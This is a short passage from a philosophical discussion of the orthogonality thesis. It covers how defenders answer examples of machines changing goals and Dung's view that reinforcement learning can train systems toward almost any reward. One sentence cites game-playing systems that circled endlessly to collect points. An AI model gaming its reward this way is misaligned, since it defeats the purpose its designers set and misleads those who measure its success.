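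Defenders of the thesis can also turn the dispute into one about words. If they answer every example of a machine changing its goal by saying that its real goal must have been something else, as Häggström answered Lindenfors, no example could count against the thesis. They need to say beforehand what a machine's final goal is and how they know, and then show that the machine can keep this goal as its abilities grow.

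Dung thinks current methods offer some support for the separation of capability from goals. In reinforcement learning, engineers can train a system to become excellent at collecting almost any reward, as long as the reward isn't too rare. Some game-playing systems have learned to circle endlessly because this earned points. But he leaves open whether engineers could use an equally wide variety of rewards to train a system that solves many complex problems in the real world. If they can't, there are some goals that superintelligent machines trained this way couldn't have, even though an ideal agent for each of those goals can be defined mathematically.
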